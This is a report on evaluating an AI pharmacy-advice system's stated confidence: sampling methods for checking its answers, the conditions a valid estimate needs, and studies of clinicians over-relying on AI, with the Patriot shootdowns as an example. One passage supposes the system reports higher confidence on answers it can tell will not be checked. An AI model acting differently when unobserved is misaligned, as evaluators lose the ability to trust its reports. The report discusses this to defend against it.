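| 0.75 | 16% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.85 | 31% | 16% | 2% |

AI systems' forecasts of their own success on whole programming tasks typically had AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.64, with success rates near 30%. Using these forecasts would therefore reduce checking by roughly 1% to 5%. A system's confidence in a single answer sometimes predicts success better, but the reduction in checking shrinks as the product becomes more reliable.

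These figures are optimistic in two ways. If the hospital has only as many unmarked answers as marked ones, the saving is half as large. The hospital also has to estimate the best weight from its marked answers, and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that doing this with 40 or fewer checked cases made estimates look more precise than they were. Real systems tend to repeat a few numbers instead of following a bell curve, so the hospital should calculate the correlation from its own results before counting on any saving.

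### Marking more of the doubtful answers

The hospital can also use confidence to decide which answers to mark. One simple method is to sort the answers into groups by confidence, mark the same share of each group at random, and average the groups' results, weighted by group size. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had grouped test cases by a model's confidence.

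Grouping answers by score captures most of the benefit of using the scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used other models' scores to sort answers into ten groups. Adding a correction like the one in prediction-powered inference then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Grouping and correction largely use the same information, so their benefits can't simply be added together.

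Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested grouping on image classifiers. Grouping images by the classifier's own confidence helped, and grouping them by a stronger classifier's confidence helped more. With the stronger classifier, the gain in precision ranged from none on some image sets to about tenfold on others.

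A more ambitious method is to check a larger share of the low-confidence answers. Suppose the system labels 8,000 answers "99%" and 2,000 answers "60%", and the pharmacists check 200 from each group. They find 2 errors in the first sample and 80 in the second. The raw error rate, 82 in 400 or 20.5%, is far too high because low-confidence answers are over-represented. To correct for this, the hospital counts each "99%" answer 40 times and each "60%" answer 10 times. That gives an estimated 80 + 800 = 880 errors in 10,000 answers, or 8.8%.

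The benefit depends on whether the confident answers are mostly right. The table shows how many answers the hospital would have to mark at random, without grouping, to match the precision of 400 marked answers under each method. In every case, the "60%" answers are wrong 40% of the time.

| True error rate of "99%" answers | Same share of each group | 200 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 574 | 1,007 |
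| 10% | 448 | 400 |
| 15% | 427 | 351 |

If the system's high confidence is justified, marking 400 answers chosen using that confidence is about as informative as marking 1,000 random ones. If 15% of the "99%" answers are wrong, the same plan is worse than ignoring confidence, because it marks too few of those answers, where most of the errors are. Fogliato and colleagues saw this happen on one set of images, where their method marked too few of the most confident answers. The hospital should therefore begin by marking equal shares from each confidence group, and mark extra doubtful answers only if its results show that the confident ones are reliable.

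### Trials of confidence-guided checking

Gligorić and colleagues used a language model's stated confidence to help choose which of its labels people should check. They asked GPT-4o to label each text and then to give the probability that the label was right. As people checked labels, the researchers learned how stated confidence related to error and sent people more of the texts where they expected larger errors. They used weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

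The method needed between about 250 and 750 human labels, depending on the quantity being estimated, to match the precision of 1,000 human labels used alone. Its intervals contained the right value at least about 90% of the time, as intended. A simpler method that sampled texts evenly and gave the model's labels full weight did worse than human labels alone on two of the five quantities. The study used an older model and estimated features of texts instead of a product's accuracy, but it shows that using a model's stated confidence can reduce the amount of human checking without making the result invalid.

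Later studies applied similar methods to testing AI models. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), a small model predicted a larger model's verdicts on which of two chatbots had answered better. The researchers obtained the larger model's verdict more often when the small model was uncertain. At one level of precision, this took about 40% of the usual budget. However, they had chosen the method's settings using earlier comparisons of other chatbots. The improvement was smaller when they learned the settings from 200 fully judged cases instead.

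Choosing which cases to check also helps less when outcomes are yes-or-no, such as right or wrong. If the predictor is nearly always right, its errors vary little from case to case, so concentrating on the doubtful cases gains less. On a set of answers that people had judged, choosing cases by uncertainty was little better than checking a fixed share at random.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the tested model's self-reports. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the researchers group the questions by how much its answers disagree. They then check more cases from the larger and more uncertain groups. The method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget across their tests, which included GPT-5.4 models.

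An earlier approach gave each question its own chance of selection, and in these tests it did no better than random sampling. One reason was that the smaller model was overconfident. Another was that the approach had to weight each selected question to correct for its chance of selection. A question with a 1 in 1,000 chance must count 1,000 times if selected, so one unexpected error can distort the estimate. Giving every question in a group the same chance avoids such extreme weights. For a hospital, the method's main attraction is that the supplier of the tested product doesn't control the signal.

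### Self-reported weak points

Self-reports can also suggest where to look for failures. Before the test, the hospital could ask the system which kinds of question it finds difficult, and pharmacists could write extra questions of those kinds. If the system gets one wrong, the error is real regardless of who suggested the topic. If it gets them all right, the committee learns little about other topics, since the system may have named easy ones. The extra questions should therefore supplement the random sample without replacing any of it. Their results must stay out of the accuracy estimate because the testers chose them for being hard.

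Models are poor at predicting their own weak subjects, but their ratings of individual questions are more promising. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a program to predict errors from all seven ratings they collected, including effort and ability. On hard tasks, its AUROC was higher than that of confidence alone, by 0.11 for three commercial models and 0.17 for nine openly available ones. The hospital could collect such ratings on thousands of old questions and have pharmacists read the hundred answers that look most likely to be wrong.

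This search would still miss weaknesses that the system doesn't recognise, so testers also need other ways to choose what to test. O'Brien suggests questions whose right answer is "no", questions that contain "except" or "other than", and pairs that ask for the same fact in opposite directions. For example, a tester might ask which drugs interact with warfarin, and then whether warfarin is listed as an interaction for one of those drugs. O'Brien also recommends testing documents with complicated tables, footnotes or contradictory information. If the system fails these questions after rating them easy, the testers have found a weakness they would have missed by relying on its self-reports.

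### Conditions for a valid estimate

The tester, not the supplier, must draw the checked sample at random from operating conditions. Suppose the system is overconfident by 5 points on day-shift questions and 15 points on night-shift questions, and each shift produces half of the hospital's questions. If the pharmacists mark only day-shift answers, the correction will be 5 points instead of 10, and the estimated accuracy will be 5 points too high, however many unmarked answers are added.

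The system must also be unable to tell which answers the pharmacists will mark. Suppose it is right 85% of the time, states 85% confidence on the answers they mark, and states 95% on the rest. The correction is then zero, and the estimate is 95%. This could happen without any intention to deceive, for instance if the marked questions came through a special test account with different instructions. The hospital can prevent it by recording every answer and its confidence before drawing the sample.

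*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used to check them. So if the supplier adjusts the system's confidence to fit the marked answers, the hospital needs a fresh sample, as it does after any recalibration.

The hospital should also set its sampling plan in advance. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used early results to decide which answers to check next, their estimates became more accurate for 17 of 19 question-answering systems. But the usual 95% intervals, calculated from all the checked answers, contained the true value only 88% to 93.5% of the time. More accurate estimates also didn't always help in picking the best system, which is what a purchasing committee has to do.

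### Rare catastrophic failures

These methods help least with the rare, dangerous errors that worry the hospital. If a system gives a potentially lethal answer once in 10,000 questions, even a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.85 has a correlation of only about 0.015 with avoiding such an answer. The formula then gives a saving of about 0.02%, or six checks in 30,000. The usual interval calculations also become unreliable when a sample contains few or no failures.

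Checking more of the answers the system is unsure about could still find some lethal errors sooner, and pharmacists could correct their causes. But it can't show that the confident answers are safe. If 99% of answers carry high confidence and pharmacists check all the others, they would still need about 30,000 error-free checks of high-confidence answers to support an error limit of 1 in 10,000.

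## What happens when operators see the system's confidence?

The tests described so far cover only a system's answers and its confidence. In the hospital, a pharmacist will use the system, and the confidence figure on the screen changes what she does. She may skip a check she would otherwise have made, or reject a right answer because it came with "70%". Testing the system alone can't detect either mistake.

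Removing the number doesn't avoid the problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people read unhedged statements as confident, so "safe together" conveys confidence even with no percentage beside it.

### Measuring reliance

*Overreliance* means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent experiments, separates measures of trust from measures of reliance. The two can differ, since a pharmacist may say she distrusts the system and still follow its advice.

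In a hypothetical example, a pharmacist answers each of 200 questions "safe" or "not safe", sees the system's answer, and then gives a final answer.

| First answers | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 140 |
| Only the system right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the pharmacist right | 20 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

On her own, the pharmacist gets 160 right (80%). The system gets 170 (85%), and the two together get 173 (86.5%).

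*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer when only the system was right at first. Here it is 21 out of 30, or 70%, and the other 30% is underreliance. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept her answer when only she was right. Here it is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and the other 40% is overreliance. Ideally both measures would be 100%.

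Simpler measures can hide the difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *switch fraction* as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. The pharmacist switched in 29 of 50 disagreements, or 58%. A colleague who accepted all 20 of the system's wrong answers and only 9 of its 30 right ones would have the same switch fraction but finish with 149 right answers, fewer than the pharmacist got alone.

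### Better trust without better decisions

Showing people a system's confidence can make their trust in it more accurate without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant completed 40 trials. In each trial, they made a prediction, saw information from an AI model, and chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the model's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Some participants also saw the model's well-calibrated confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

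Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the confidence had this effect even when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. But it made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final decisions.

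Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both the participants and the model. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so displaying that confidence could change few decisions. When its confidence was low, participants were right to be wary, but their own predictions were no better. They were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, averaging 65% correct compared with the model's 75%.

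The invented table shows how much this overlap matters. If the pharmacist relied on the system perfectly, she would get 190 answers right, missing only the 10 questions that both get wrong. If both were exactly as accurate as before but all 30 of the system's errors fell on questions that the pharmacist also got wrong, perfect reliance would give 170 right answers. That is the same as using the system alone, and no confidence display could raise that number, however well calibrated it was.

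The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A larger study found the same split between trust and decisions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants saw the models' explanations but no confidence figures. The models' word probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates.

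The researchers then tested explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain, as they should be. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. A supplier could therefore make a product seem more reliable by having it write longer explanations.

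When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, people gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at identifying wrong answers. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

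Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you can do something about it. The hospital's pharmacist can open the drug reference, so a good display might help her more than it helped these participants. But she loses that advantage if the reference is down or she has no time to read it.

### Miscalibrated displays and expressions of doubt

A badly calibrated confidence display can make an AI's advice less helpful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (calibrated) and 80% for the third (overconfident). The advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated display, but by only 7.2 points with the overconfident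 one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident.

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

To see whether warning people would help, the researchers ran the experiment again with 126 participants. This time they told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice question. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected right advice more often, so their overall results did not significantly improve. If the hospital finds that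 the software is right 88% of the time when it shows "95%", it would probably do better to have the software show 88% than to put a warning beside the 95%.

The wording of doubt also matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions each. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and all could look things up elsewhere. For some, half the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than those who saw AI answers with no doubt expressed. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

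This result doesn't show that expressing doubt helps in general. The researchers added doubt to randomly chosen answers, and the AI was right on only half the questions, so anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help. If a system were right 95% of the time, the same random doubts might make a pharmacist waste time checking correct answers. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the exact wording with users before release.

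### Recent trials with clinicians

Professionals can check a system's answers against their own knowledge. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 physicians working in dermatology did this. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

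This is a large gain, but by the study's counts the system's answers alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions. If the physicians had relied on it perfectly, they would have reached 94%. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but still rejected some good advice and followed some bad advice.

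Citations acted much like a confidence display. When physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the support, so some may have seen support because they already believed the system's answer. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that adding sources to a screen reduces overreliance.

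Other trials also suggest that a person with an AI system doesn't necessarily do better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomized trials with physicians. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnosis. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In the third, AI assistance improved diagnosis. Adding a physician didn't automatically improve on the AI alone in the second or third trial. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people did much worse than the AI in a different experiment. They got about 50% right after seeing the AI's answers, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

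Clinicians can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system with 16 clinicians and found that their confidence increased significantly but their diagnostic accuracy did not. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. If the hospital asked its pharmacists whether the display helped, they might sincerely say yes even if their decisions were no better.

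Results from ordinary work can be more encouraging. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* compared junior doctors' readings with and without AI. The AI led them to change 4.1% of diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100.

### The Patriot shootdowns

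During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's identification equipment did not answer the battery's signal, probably because its power supply had failed.

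The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. Either way, they had little time to question what the screen showed.

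Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that operational tests had shown for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The army assumed that operators would make up for the system's errors, and nobody tested whether they could. A hospital makes the same assumption if it accepts a system with a known error rate because "a pharmacist will always be there to catch mistakes".

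Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the first shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. This safeguard failed to prevent the second shootdown. Radar interference caused the display to show a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

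The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot engaged 9 enemy ballistic missiles during the war, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The two wrongful shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 US Patriot engagements, though only about 1 in 20,000 friendly flights was shot down. When real threats are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can make a large share of the alarms false, and a crew that has learned to trust every alarm will act on the false ones too.

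The battery's poor communications and its lack of one set of identification codes were causes, as well as trust in the system. But trust was sometimes justified, since Patriot engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A crew that questioned every alarm might have let a missile through. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

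The army changed its training to include similar incidents and teach crews to question a classification. But Hawley reports that such incidents still happened in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He doubts that people can stay alert through long periods when an automated system works well, and concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

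### An acceptance test for the pharmacist and the system

The hospital should therefore test its pharmacists and the product together. It could use old questions with known answers, so that no patient is at risk, and randomly assign each question to one of three conditions: the pharmacist works without the system, sees only its answer, or sees its answer and stated confidence. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the system's answers, and comparing the last two shows the effect of displaying its confidence. A test that only compared pharmacists with and without the full product couldn't separate these effects.

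Each pharmacist should see a question only once. In one of the designs that *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses, radiologists reviewed 50 cases without AI help and then again with it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the help from that of a second look. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* has a similar limitation. Trainee radiologists changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output, but no group read the images twice without AI.

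To calculate the reliance measures, the testers also need to know what the pharmacist thought before she saw the system's answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) recorded each participant's first diagnosis and confidence, the AI's prediction and confidence, and the final diagnosis. But asking for a first answer may make a pharmacist think harder than she would on a shift. The hospital could ask for first answers in a separate part of the test and run the main comparison without them.

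The testers should record both the pharmacist's answer and what she would do for the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. A pharmacist might likewise recognise an interaction but release the drugs anyway because the screen shows "safe together, 95% sure".

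Overreliance is hard to measure when a system is seldom wrong. If the system gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and the pharmacists would have been right on 40 of the other 50, relative self-reliance is estimated from only 40 cases. An estimate of 60% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Testers can add cases by planting wrong answers with high stated confidence, but if they plant too many, the pharmacists will become more suspicious than they would be on the wards.

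The timing of these errors matters too. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of the fall those suggestions caused.

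The hospital could test this by showing one group of pharmacists a planted error on the fifth question and another group the same error after 50 right answers. With 40 people in each group, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 50% would be clear, but a fall to 70% could easily be due to chance. Several hospitals could run the test together to get enough pharmacists.

Both groups should do some sessions at the pace of the busiest night shift, with the usual interruptions. A pharmacist who catches nine in ten planted errors when she has five minutes per question may catch far fewer when she has thirty seconds. The hospital needs to know how many she catches when rushed, because that is when she is most likely to rely on the display.

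The committee should decide before the test what counts as a pass, as it does for the product. It could require that pharmacists who see the system's confidence miss no more of the dangerous interactions, within a stated margin, than those who see only the answer, and that they spend less time on checks. If the display fails this test, the hospital can hide the number and still let the software use it to decide which questions to send to a pharmacist.
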